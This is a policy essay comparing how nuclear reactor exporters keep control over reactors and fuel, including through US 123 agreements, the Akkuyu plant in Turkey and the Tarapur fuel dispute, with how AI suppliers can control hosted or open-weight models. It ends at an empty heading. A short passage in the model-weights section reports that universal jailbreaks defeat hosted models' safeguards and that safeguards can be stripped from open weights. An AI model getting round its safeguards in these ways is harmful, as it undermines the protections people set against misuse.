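# How suppliers keep control of exported nuclear reactors, and whether AI exporters can do the same

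## What a supplier can keep when it sells a reactor or an AI model

Countries that export nuclear power reactors usually keep some control over them after the sale. The supplier may own and run the plant, as arranged for Russia's Akkuyu plant in Turkey. It may be the only practical source of fuel, or it may take the used fuel home, as Russia agreed to do for Iran's Bushehr reactor. At the least, it holds the buyer to a contract on how the plant and its fuel may be used. Retained control is the general name for such powers, whether they come from contract, ownership or technical design.

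Companies that sell AI models abroad face a problem similar to that of reactor suppliers, because the useful technology they sell can also help people do harm. The buyer of a reactor wants electricity, but the supplier worries that the plant, or the materials and skills that come with it, will help the buyer build a nuclear weapon. An AI supplier, or its government, worries that a model sold to answer questions and do work will also help somebody break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon.

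Reactor suppliers have had far longer than AI suppliers to work out how to keep control of what they export. The first US nuclear cooperation agreements with Canada and Taiwan date from 1955. The reactor trade also has few sellers, and Russia has recently been well ahead of the others. It connected 11 exported reactors to the grids of six countries between 2000 and 2021 (Bowen and Apostoaei, 2022, *Comparing Government Financing of Reactor Exports*). At the start of 2022 it had 13 more under construction abroad, more than all other exporters combined, partly because it offered state-backed loans that private American firms could not match.

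### From uranium to plutonium

Fuel is most of what a reactor supplier can control. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2010), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235. The heat in a reactor comes mainly from splitting uranium-235 atoms, and most power plants need fuel that contains 3 to 5% of it. To raise the concentration, a conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in fast centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall. Each centrifuge raises the concentration very little, so operators link many of them. Operators can use the same process to keep enriching past 5% until they have highly enriched uranium, which is bomb material.

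A fabrication plant then presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks the pellets in metal tubes, and bundles about 179 to 264 tubes into each fuel assembly. A typical core holds 121 to 193 assemblies, and operators replace about a third of them every 12 to 24 months, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle*. So a reactor's fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count, and the buyer has to keep ordering more.

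Inside the core, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium. Part of that plutonium also splits, supplying about a third of the reactor's energy. The rest remains in the spent fuel, which is roughly 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% waste. Spent fuel is so hot and radioactive that it sits under water for several years. To extract the plutonium, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates its parts chemically. A simple bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium. Charles Ferguson of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies estimated around 2004 that Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would extract about seven tonnes a year from 800 tonnes of spent fuel.

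### Why the reactor itself is the smaller worry

When Ferguson wrote, about three-quarters of the world's commercial reactors were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Suppliers have long considered these reactors fairly safe to sell, and enrichment and reprocessing plants dangerous, because producing the material is the hard part of making a bomb. It took more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, according to Bunn (2021), in *Perspectives on proliferation-resistance (and terror-resistance)*, a briefing for a committee of the US National Academies. A state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant can make bomb material whenever it chooses. A light-water reactor alone isn't enough, because its fresh fuel is too weakly enriched and its plutonium stays in the spent fuel unless the state also builds a reprocessing plant, which outsiders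 have a reasonable chance of detecting. Bunn therefore rates the risk from safeguarded reactors alone as usually modest.

The barrier to making a bomb from a power reactor's plutonium is the missing reprocessing plant. The quality of the plutonium adds little protection, although people used to say that it makes poor bombs. Ferguson cites a National Academy of Sciences finding that even a "fizzle" with such plutonium would yield about one kiloton, with a radius of destruction around a third that of the Hiroshima bomb.

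Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004) argued in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* that this barrier is much weaker than suppliers assumed. They accepted that light-water reactors are generally preferable to other kinds, but warned that a buyer could hide a small enrichment or reprocessing plant and use the reactor's fuel to get a head start. A secret enrichment plant that starts from fresh reactor fuel needs only a fifth of the capacity it would need with natural uranium. If the operator removes fuel early, after one cycle, the plutonium in it is close to weapons grade. Henry Sokolski's preface notes that the IAEA failed for a time to detect the enrichment programmes of Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

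Bunn and Gilinsky's group disagree mostly about how likely a hidden plant is to be detected, and neither estimates the probability. They agree that enrichment and reprocessing technology is a worse export than reactors. But the 2004 argument implies that a supplier could have perfect control of the reactor it sold and still be surprised by a hidden plant.

### Inspections and conditions of supply

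The usual way to keep track of the fuel is through safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to check that a state is not misusing its nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful use. Safeguards rely mainly on bookkeeping, in which the state declares what it has and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Tamper-proof seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

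An ordinary safeguards agreement covers only the sites that the state has declared. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors demand more information and go to more places. By September 2026, 146 were in force. Even after the fullest inspection, the agency can only report a suspected violation and rely on others to act.

The supplier's own conditions sit on top of the safeguards, in a treaty-like agreement between the two governments. For the United States the terms come from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and officials call the results "123 agreements". Congress tightened the Act in 1978. Four years earlier India had exploded a device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water, for which it had given peaceful-use assurances that nobody had the right to verify. Kerr and Nikitin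 (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, set out the nine criteria an agreement must now meet. A buyer without recognised nuclear weapons has to guarantee, among other things, that:

- safeguards on what it receives will last in perpetuity;
- it will not use the supplies for any explosive or military purpose;
- it will not pass them on, enrich them or reprocess them without US approval;
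- the United States may demand everything back, including plutonium made with it, if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its safeguards agreement.

The President can exempt a country from a criterion, but an exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it.

The approval clauses are consent rights, and how much they restrict a buyer depends on how Washington uses them. From 1978, Japan had to ask for US consent each time it wanted to send American-origin spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A new agreement in 1988 gave it advance consent for thirty years. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, a commitment that became known as the "gold standard". The Act does not require this commitment, and few other countries have wanted to make it.

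Saudi Arabia's agreement with the United States, which went to Congress in August 2026, leaves a path to enrichment of up to 20% and does not oblige the kingdom to adopt the Additional Protocol, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, adds that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study. The institute expects the agreement to enter into force in December. In *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International expects any enrichment plant to be a "blackbox", with an American consortium owning and managing the centrifuges in Saudi Arabia. That arrangement is unconfirmed, and two side letters on implementation remain secret. If it goes ahead, the United States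 will have dropped its refusal to allow Saudi enrichment in exchange for American ownership of the centrifuges.

### A model is a file

An AI supplier has to protect a file of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts billions of these numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, while running the trained model to answer a request takes far less. Anyone who has the weights therefore has most of what the training produced, and needs only suitable chips to use it.

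A supplier can sell the use of a model without handing over the file. Under hosted access, the buyer sends requests over a network, and the supplier, or a host it trusts, runs the model and returns the results. At the other extreme is an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains that the Chinese developer Z.ai can guard its own hosted service, but users who run its weights on their own hardware can strip out the safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, though the company hosting the model can at least patch it. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", wordings that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in models from xAI and Google.

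Hosting a model, which means keeping the weights and selling access, is like keeping a reactor and selling its electricity. The comparison makes hosting look a little safer than it is, because nobody can make a bomb out of electricity, but a model's answer can itself be dangerous, as working attack code is. A supplier that keeps the weights therefore still has to worry about what the model sends out.

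The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall model weights after release. When a buyer returns a fuel assembly to the supplier, the buyer no longer has it. A buyer that returns a file of weights, or swears to have deleted it, may still have a perfect copy on another disk, and no inspector can count copies the way the IAEA counts assemblies. Fuel also runs down, while weights do not wear out with use.

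Most people who use open weights download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a big cloud company's servers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could apply to those services. A ban would probably deter ordinary firms, but it would do little about a foreign government with its own data centre, and the article concedes that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem.

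### Four powers and two tests

After selling a reactor or an AI model, a supplier may still be able to see how the buyer uses it, refuse a particular use, stop further supply, or recover what it has already delivered. A supplier often has one of these four powers without the others.

| Power | Reactor under a 123 agreement | Model the supplier hosts | Weights the buyer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | IAEA accounts, seals, cameras and inspections | Records of requests and responses | None, unless the hardware reports back |
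| Refuse a use | Consent rights over enrichment, reprocessing and resale | Filters that block a request or a response | Built-in safeguards, which the buyer can remove |
| Stop supply | No more fuel or parts | Closing the account | No newer versions |
| Recover | Right to demand return | Nothing to recover | A promise to delete |

Entries in the same row can differ widely in strength. A consent right is a promise by the buyer, which a government can break if it decides to reprocess. A filter on a hosted model can block an answer before it is sent, though it can also fail. Stopping supply takes effect slowly for a reactor, which runs on the fuel already in its core until the next refuelling, whereas a host can close an account in moments. The reactor seller's large apparent advantage in recovery is only a right to demand its exports back. The law allows that demand after the buyer has tested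 a bomb or expelled inspectors, when the buyer is least likely to comply.

Each power then has to face two questions. Does it prevent misuse, and what does it cost the buyer in dependence?

The Atomic Energy Act contains a standard for prevention that is worth borrowing for AI. Before approving reprocessing at a newer plant, US officials must give foremost weight to "timely warning", meaning they would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. Sokolski complained in 2004 that the IAEA reviewed its camera tapes in Iran only every 90 days, while a prepared state might need only a few weeks to make a bomb. The time between misuse and harm may be far shorter with AI, and a supplier that reads its records a day after an attack will detect the misuse too late to prevent the harm.

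Dependence is harder to measure. The most useful single figure is replacement time, or how long a buyer who is cut off would need to get an equivalent elsewhere. It also matters what else the supplier might use its power for. AGSI recounts that after the Saudi agreement was announced, President Trump insisted it would go ahead only if the kingdom joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and joining the Accords has nothing to do with enrichment. Buyers of AI have similar reasons for caution. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* notes that some want their own model weights because they consider their health or security data too sensitive to share with an outside company.

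A supplier can sometimes gain control without making the buyer more dependent. Inspection by the IAEA, for example, gives the supplier's government some assurance but no way to shut the reactor down. A buyer also depends less on any one seller if it has a good substitute. AI buyers may have one, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. But a buyer that the supplier has cut off for misuse can turn to the same substitute.

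## Owning and running the plant in another country

A supplier keeps the most control over a reactor if it never hands the reactor over. In a build-own-operate project, the foreign supplier pays for, builds and owns the plant, and runs it until it closes. The host country buys the electricity, much as a customer buys access to a hosted AI model.

The first nuclear project on these terms is Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, where Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, is building four reactors of 1,200 megawatts each. The two governments signed the agreement in May 2010. In mid-November 2026 the first reactor still had no fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). The model therefore has no operating record yet, and the only evidence for judging it is the contract and the sixteen years of preparation and construction.

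### How it differs from an ordinary sale

In a turnkey sale, the vendor builds the plant for an agreed price and hands it over ready to run. If the price is fixed, the vendor pays for overruns, but the plant may still be late. *Managing the Risks of Nuclear Energy*, a 2016 study by the Turkish think tank EDAM, cites Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which ran years late under such a contract. After the handover, the vendor has no say in daily operation.

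Under build-operate-transfer, the supplier finances the plant, runs it for a fixed term to recover its money from electricity sales, and then gives it to a local owner. EDAM points out that an operator has little reason to invest in a plant it is about to lose, and may not recover its costs before the term ends. Build-own-operate avoids both problems because there is no handover, but it leaves the host with no date for taking ownership.

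| | Turnkey | Build-operate-transfer | Build-own-operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finances construction | Buyer, often with a loan | Supplier | Supplier |
| Who runs the plant | Buyer | Supplier, then a local company | Supplier |
| How the supplier earns | Agreed price | Power sales for a fixed term | Power sales for the plant's life |
| Who owns it at the end | Buyer | Local company | Supplier |

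According to Stein's *The Turkish (Nuclear) Model?* (2013), Turkey from 1983 asked bidders for build-operate-transfer, in which the foreign company would build and run the plant and then hand it over to Turkey. But Turkey refused to guarantee that bidders would get their money back, and talks with Canadian, German and Japanese companies failed over this. Turkey later dropped the demand for a handover. Stein dates the change to the mid-1990s, while the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security for Nuclear Newcomers* dates it to 2008.

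The 2008 tender drew a single bid, from a Russian-led group. Turkey rejected the first price, 21.16 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and was still negotiating a revised price of 15.35 when a court ruling ended the tender, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The two governments then agreed a deal directly. After several failed attempts, Turkey had only one willing supplier, which probably explains much about the terms it accepted.

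### The terms of the 2010 agreement

Rosatom began by setting up a project company in Turkey in December 2010, which Turkish commercial law governs. Russian state companies held all the shares at the start. They may sell some, but the Russian share can never fall below 51%, according to *Nuclear power developments*, in which the Turkish lawyers Lale and Yazgan summarised the agreement shortly after Turkey's parliament approved it.

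Turkey provides the site free of charge, and the company raises the money. The parliament's foreign affairs committee stressed in its report on the agreement, TBMM's *Türkiye Cumhuriyeti Hükümeti ile Rusya Federasyonu Hükümeti Arasında Türkiye Cumhuriyetinde Akkuyu Sahasında* (2010), that the company would carry the whole financial burden and risk. The estimated cost at the time was 20 billion dollars.

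The company then needs permission from Turkish regulators. The committee expected the company to apply within a year of the agreement taking effect and to receive the licences one or two years after that. But Turkey's atomic energy authority issued the main construction licence for unit 1 in April 2018, nearly eight years after the signing. The agreement allows seven years for building the first unit, counted from the receipt of all permits, and the other units should follow at yearly intervals.

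As owner, the company chooses its builders. Power Technology reported that the company ended its contract with the Turkish firm IC Ictas and gave the remaining work to TSM Enerji without explaining why. The decision did not fall to Turkey's government, because the government is not the customer for the construction work.

Most of the staff come from the Russian side, which also trains Turkish citizens for free. The committee's report presents this as a gain for Turkey. It mentions at least about 250 qualified Turkish specialists who had no nuclear industry to work in.

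Once a unit is running, a Turkish state company buys part of its output for 15 years at an average of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. It must buy 70% of the electricity from units 1 and 2 and 30% from units 3 and 4, which is half the output of the whole plant. Rosatom's company sells the rest on the Turkish market. When the guaranteed purchases end, Rosatom's company pays the Turkish state 20% of its net profit for as long as the plant produces electricity, which the committee put at roughly another 45 years.

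Finally, the company has to dismantle the plant and manage the waste, including spent fuel, some of which may go back to Russia. It pays 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour into a fund for waste and the same into a fund for decommissioning, according to *Nuclear Energy Agenda of Turkey* by Mercan (2013), then Turkey's deputy energy minister. At that rate, a unit running at full output would bring each fund about 14 million dollars a year. Rosatom's fuel subsidiary has a contract to estimate decommissioning costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Work under way on Akkuyu decommissioning costs*.

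### What Rosatom stands to lose

Much of the worry about Akkuyu is about what Russia could do to Turkey by owning it. The guaranteed purchases show that Russia would also lose if it used that power. Suppose unit 1 runs at 90% of its capacity:

- 1,200 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 9.46 billion kilowatt-hours a year
- 70% of that = about 6.62 billion kilowatt-hours, which Turkey must buy
- 6.62 billion × 0.1235 dollars = about 818 million dollars a year

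A unit that stood idle during a political quarrel would therefore cost its owner about 68 million dollars a month in guaranteed sales, plus whatever it would have earned on the open market. The four units together would bring in about 2.3 billion dollars a year under the guarantee, or 35 billion over 15 years. That money has to cover fuel, staff, interest and a construction bill that has since grown to 24 or 25 billion dollars.

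The agreement does not allow the average price to rise with inflation. The company may vary the price from year to year, up to 15.33 cents, to make sure it recovers its money, but EDAM found that nobody had published how this would work. EDAM thought some critics exaggerated the risk that Rosatom would pass the cost of delays on to Turkish consumers, since the guaranteed price has a ceiling and the remaining power has to compete on the market. Turkey does risk having to buy at 12.35 cents when cheaper electricity is available.

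According to Stein's summary, whichever side is responsible for a delay pays for it. The company also has to make up any shortfall in the electricity it promised, but two opposition members of the Turkish parliament, Şükrü Elekdağ and Onur Öymen, complained in their dissent to the committee's report that they could find no penalty if it didn't. The rule on delay is also hard to apply to the delay caused by Western sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, because Turkey could blame Russia and Rosatom could blame the West.

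The supplier is also likely to have less to lose as time passes. During construction, Rosatom spends billions and earns nothing from the plant, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Turkey. In the first 15 years of operation, it recovers that money by selling electricity at a guaranteed price. After that, with most of its investment perhaps repaid, it can better afford to let a reactor stand idle, while Turkey will have come to rely on the electricity.

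### What Turkey can refuse

Turkey gave up ownership of the plant but kept several powers over it, the most ordinary of which is regulation. Its Nuclear Regulatory Authority, which now supervises the plant, can withhold a permit, and inspectors can demand changes. The energy market regulator also controls the company's generating licence, which it granted for 49 years from June 2017, according to Azernews' *Turkey grants 49-year electricity generation license to Akkuyu NPP Contractor* (2017). A reactor that starts in 2027 and lasts its intended 60 years will still have two decades to run when that licence expires in 2066, so the owner will need Turkish permission to keep selling its power.

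Turkey also has a say in how the company is run. Article 5 of the agreement makes the distribution of shares, the appointment of directors and the funding of the project "subject to the consent of the Turkish Party", to protect national security and the economy. Energy minister Alparslan Bayraktar cited this clause in a February 2025 letter that an investigative news site obtained. The Middle East Forum's *Turkey Weighs Forcible Takeover of Russian-Built Nuclear Power Plant* presents the letter as a contingency plan for seizing the plant.

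That reading goes well beyond the words quoted from the letter and the agreement. A right of consent lets Turkey block a director it dislikes, but it doesn't let Turkey appoint one, let alone take the shares. In his quoted remarks, Bayraktar offers reassurance that the company is Turkish, that Turkish law applies to it, and that the agreement protects national interests whether or not a local investor holds shares. The word "takeover" comes from the author, Abdullah Bozkurt, a persistent critic of the Turkish government.

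The parties can end the agreement on a year's notice, and disputes they can't settle go to arbitration in The Hague. Turkey could also use its police to seize the plant, as any state can on its own territory, but it would lose most of the Russian staff and further fuel from the Russian supplier. Russia can't take the reactors home. Either side could stop the plant but couldn't easily run it without the other.

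At Akkuyu, the supplier owns the plant and the host country holds the consent rights, so each has leverage over the other. In American nuclear agreements, by contrast, the supplier holds consent rights that limit what a buyer may do with its own plant.

### Sanctions, money and a slipping date

The first political test came in November 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border. Russia announced economic measures against Turkey, and work on Akkuyu stopped for a short time, according to Daily Sabah (2017). The project resumed as relations recovered. This is some evidence that a political crisis can disrupt the project, and also that Russia didn't want to abandon its investment. The halt delayed construction but didn't reduce Turkey's electricity supply, because the plant wasn't running yet. A similar halt with four working reactors would do more harm, since the finished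 plant should supply about 10% of the country's electricity.

Elekdağ and Öymen warned of this kind of dependence in 2010. They wrote that Turkey already bought 64% of its natural gas from Russia and that about half of its electricity depended on Russia. They expected Akkuyu to raise that share to as much as 70%. The current estimate that the plant will supply 10% of Turkey's electricity makes their figure look high, but it doesn't undermine their basic point that Turkey was buying a new source of energy from the supplier it already depended on most.

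Sanctions then showed that Rosatom's control of the project also had limits. German export restrictions stopped Siemens Energy from delivering substation equipment, so Rosatom had to sign a new contract with a Chinese supplier. *Turkey's nuclear power plant*, a September 2025 analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, also lists turbines, control systems and radiation-resistant materials among the parts that Rosatom had trouble getting from the West. Germany delayed the work even though it had no stake in the plant and no agreement with Turkey about it. When a supplier relies on other countries' components, those countries also have some control over the project.

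Financing ran into similar trouble because banks were wary of transactions with Russia and funds meant for the plant were stuck in the United States. In response, Turkey and Russia tested an arrangement to pay for the plant without moving money out of Turkey. The state gas company, BOTAŞ, would pay what it owes for Russian gas into the project company's account. In December 2025 Bayraktar announced $9 billion in new Russian financing, which he thought would most likely be used in 2026 and 2027 (Reuters, *Turkey says Russia gave it $9 billion in new financing*, 2025).

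OSW concludes that the plant will give Russia another way to pressure Turkey for decades, but that sanctions on Russia have for now strengthened Turkey's bargaining position, for example on gas prices. Both conclusions seem right, because Russia needs Turkey's cooperation to finish the plant and will need it less afterwards.

Rosatom has also tried for years to share the cost by selling up to 49% of the company that owns the plant. A Turkish consortium was going to buy a stake, according to World Nuclear News' *Turkish consortium to buy into Akkuyu project*, but the sale evidently fell through, since Rosatom still held 99.2% in 2021. In July 2025 it opened talks with investors from China, India, the Middle East and Turkey. Rosatom acknowledged in Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom seeks Akkuyu investors* that any partner needs Turkish approval, and according to OSW, Turkey also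 has the right of first refusal.

By April 2026 Rosatom's chief, Alexey Likhachev, was describing "substantive discussions" with Turkish companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish firms in talks with Rosatom for Akkuyu nuclear plant stakes*. In November he said confidential negotiations were under way. A Turkish minority owner would see more of the company's business from the inside and share its losses, but it couldn't outvote Rosatom because of the 51% floor.

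The start date has slipped repeatedly. Officials once spoke of 2020, then of October 2023, the centenary of the Turkish republic. Nuclear fuel arrived at the site in April 2023 and has been stored there since. In June 2026 engineers loaded 163 dummy assemblies, exact copies with no nuclear material, to rehearse loading the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Dummy fuel successfully loaded in Akkuyu 1* (2026).

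At the end of that month, Likhachev expected to load fuel in the autumn, after starting the "hot tests" in July, which run the plant's systems under standard operating conditions but without nuclear fuel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). In mid-November the unit was still being prepared for those tests, and Likhachev hoped to load fuel as early as December and deliver electricity in January or February 2027.

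### Bomb material and accidents

A foreign operator can make it harder for the host country to divert plutonium to weapons. To get at the plutonium in Akkuyu's spent fuel, Turkey would have to remove large, highly radioactive assemblies from a plant staffed by Russian state employees. It could hardly do this in secret, and expelling the Russians first would itself be a clear warning. Stein, writing about Jordan's plan for a similar deal, argued that if Russia supplied the fuel and took back the waste, safety would replace proliferation as the main risk.

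However, the barrier protects only the plant itself. The operator would not see a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant elsewhere in the country, the danger Gilinsky's group stressed in 2004. The protection also depends on the supplier's politics, because Russian staff who noticed something odd would report it to Moscow, which might not tell anyone else. International safeguards therefore remain necessary.

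Another objection is that the host learns from the plant even if it doesn't own it. Kyriakides (2022), in *The Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant in Turkey*, cites a US Air Force colonel who wrote in 2011 that Turkey's energy programme could provide experience for a later weapons programme. He also quotes President Erdoğan telling the United Nations in 2019 that nuclear power should be either forbidden for all or permissible for everyone. Neither quotation is evidence of a weapons programme, and Kyriakides calls the president's statements "Delphic". Running a power reactor also teaches people little about enrichment or reprocessing. But the free training that makes the deal attractive to Turkey also gives it more nuclear specialists, and the supplier can't use a contract to take back what they have learned.

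Build-own-operate looks weakest on safety. According to Stein, Allison Macfarlane, then chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned that the model lets newcomers to nuclear energy outsource everything, including regulation, to foreign companies. A country that buys a turnkey plant has to train people to run it, and some of them can later work for the regulator, but one that buys only electricity may never develop that expertise.

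EDAM explains why this matters using the economics of public contracts. A company that both builds and runs a plant has a strong incentive to keep the total cost down. Some savings benefit everybody, such as spending more on construction to save on repairs, but others lower quality. The arrangement therefore suits a host only if it can define the quality it wants, check it, and punish the company for falling short. For nuclear safety, that requires a competent and independent regulator, which the countries most drawn to build-own-operate often don't have yet.

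Turkey was in that position when EDAM studied it in 2016. Its atomic energy authority was supposed to both regulate nuclear power and coordinate research and development, and the prime minister had influence over licensing. The authority's nuclear safety department had 76 staff in 2015. EDAM added that Rosatom isn't an ordinary company. If the Russian state covers its losses, Rosatom has less reason to cut corners to save money, but perhaps also less reason to fear for its reputation.

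Some of this has changed. Turkey now has a separate nuclear regulator. In 2026 the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, also sent 17 experts from six countries to examine unit 1 for more than two weeks. Such a visit is useful, but the experts can't order the company to do anything.

It is less clear who would pay for an accident. Lale and Yazgan read the agreement as requiring insurance for both construction and operation, while Elekdağ and Öymen read it as requiring insurance only for construction. Stein predicted that the operator, its government and the host country might each expect one of the others to pay for the clean-up.

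Turkey's strongest check on the operator is its regulator's power to shut a reactor down. A shutdown would deprive Rosatom of its income from the unit, but Turkey would have to get the electricity elsewhere. The amount to replace will be small while one unit is running and about four times as large when the plant is complete.

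## Supplying the fuel: leverage and dependence

Most countries that buy a foreign reactor own and run it themselves, unlike Turkey at Akkuyu. But they still need fuel, and a supplier that can withhold it has some power over the plant. That power depends mostly on how long the buyer can run the plant on the fuel it already has, and how long it would need to find another seller.

Several companies sell enriched uranium, and their products are much alike, but each type of fuel assembly fits only one family of reactors. Most Western reactors take square assemblies, while the VVER, the reactor that Russia exports, takes hexagonal ones. A new manufacturer has to design an assembly that works next to the old ones in the same core, and then convince the country's regulator that it is safe. For most of the VVER's history, nearly all operators bought their assemblies from TVEL, which now belongs to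 Rosatom.

Long contracts strengthen the supplier's position. Rosatom has agreed to supply the fuel for Egypt's El Dabaa plant for as long as the plant exists, according to *Rosatom 2025*, a report by Nikitin and Gorchakov (2026) for the environmental group Bellona.

### How long a reactor runs after a cut-off

A VVER-1000, the 1,000-megawatt version, holds 163 assemblies, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom receives confirmation from Westinghouse on fuel for Khmelnytskyi NPP's potential reactors*. If the operator replaces a third of them every 12 months, it needs about 54 new assemblies a year.

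Suppose the supplier stops all deliveries today. On the next refuelling date the operator has nothing fresh to load. It can stretch the old fuel for some weeks at falling power, and then it has to shut the reactor down. Leaving out those weeks, the time before output falls is:

time left in the current cycle + (reloads in store × length of a cycle)

| Fresh fuel in store | 12-month cycle | 18-month cycle |
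|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 12 months | 0 to 18 months |
| One reload | 12 to 24 months | 18 to 36 months |
| Two reloads | 24 to 36 months | 36 to 54 months |

The ranges are wide because the effect depends heavily on when the supplier cuts off fuel. A supplier that wanted to do harm would stop deliveries just before a refuelling.

If a supplier cuts off fuel, a country with several reactors loses them one at a time. A country that has four reactors, refuels one every three months and holds no spare fuel would lose the first within three months and the last within a year. If it had one reload in store for each reactor, the shutdowns would start a year later. Fuel in the core therefore acts a little like a chip licence that expires, except that the supplier can't shorten the fuel's life after delivery.

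### Tarapur: the bargain of 1963

India faced a fuel cut-off at Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, where General Electric built two reactors totalling about 380 megawatts. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reproduces the deal India and the United States signed in August 1963. For thirty years, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed. India would run the plant only on that uranium and material produced in it.

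The agreement also barred India from holding more American fuel than one full loading of the plant, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. India insisted on a sentence explaining that it accepted controls on the reactors because they would use only American fuel. If the deliveries stopped, India could argue that the controls no longer had a basis.

Congress responded to India's 1974 nuclear test with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which changed the terms for Tarapur even though the plutonium in the device had not come from there. After a two-year grace period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, had to refuse fuel to any country that kept some of its nuclear facilities outside safeguards, unless it was a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The President could overrule the commission, and Congress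 could overrule the President.

India already had safeguards at Tarapur but refused them at the plants it had built itself unless the nuclear-armed states accepted the same. It also objected that a 1978 American law couldn't change a 1963 agreement.

### Tarapur: the fuel runs late, then stops

Deliveries had started running late in 1975. B. V. Desai, a member of the Indian parliament, put the delays at 20 to 104 weeks in a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981).

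The uncertainty may have reduced the electricity India got from the plant well before the supply stopped. According to the State Department, in documents printed with hearings of two U.S. Senate committees (1980), the operators were loading only 60 to 65 fresh assemblies a year, largely because they weren't sure of getting more, and this had reduced power to about 70% of the design level. NRC staff pointed out that the plant was also short of space for its spent fuel, so the fear of a cut-off may not explain the whole loss.

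In January 1980, the same staff calculated how long India could go without another shipment of American uranium. The uranium went first to a factory in Hyderabad, which made it into fuel assemblies. They found that the factory would run short that September, but the reactors had enough finished fuel that a shipment could leave as late as February 1982 and still reach them in time. The State Department thought the United States had to keep the factory supplied as well as the reactors, which brought the deadline forward by about 18 months and made the need look much more urgent.

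With that shipment, India would have enough fuel for 488 assemblies, or eight refuellings of 60 assemblies, four for each reactor. Each cycle took 12 months of running and 3 months of refuelling, so the plant could run into 1984. It could have run longer if India had ordered a better mix of enrichments. Every assembly needed uranium at three enrichments, and India would have enough of the lowest for 575 new assemblies but enough of the highest for only 402.

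The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two licences to export about 38 tons of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and in June 1980 President Carter overruled it. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told senators that India was practising a kind of blackmail. The spent fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India maintained that it could do what it liked with the spent fuel if the Americans stopped supplying new fuel.

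Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, cited the same danger as a reason to send the fuel. He warned that if the United States refused, India might reprocess the spent fuel, leave the safeguards agreement and ignore the American veto on passing the material to others, and that the Soviet Union might take over as supplier. He argued that sending the fuel would keep India's promises in force for another year or two.

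Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner who later co-wrote the 2004 warning about light-water reactors, saw the weakness in this argument. The plutonium would still be there after the two shipments, so the same argument would justify every later one until 1993. His logic seems right. The spent fuel had given the buyer leverage over the supplier, and each delivery would eventually add to that leverage.

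Congress let Carter's decision stand. India received the shipment due in 1979, but in April 1981 it was still waiting for the one due in 1980. American negotiators had just said that their law left no hope of further fuel, and had suggested ending the agreement amicably. In that month's parliamentary debate, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that "Tarapur will not stop" even if the American supply did.

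He was right. In November 1982, 19 months after those talks, the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel in America's place, on the terms of the 1963 agreement. When the agreement expired in 1993, France stopped too, because by then it also required safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities. China supplied fuel in 1995, and Russia did so in 2001 and 2006 over American objections.

According to records of the time, the United States was still delivering fuel several years after the mid-1970s, and India found a substitute before its reactors ran out. These records don't support the claim by Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, that the American cut-off came in the mid-1970s and left the plant "high and dry".

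### Tarapur: the quarrel over reprocessing

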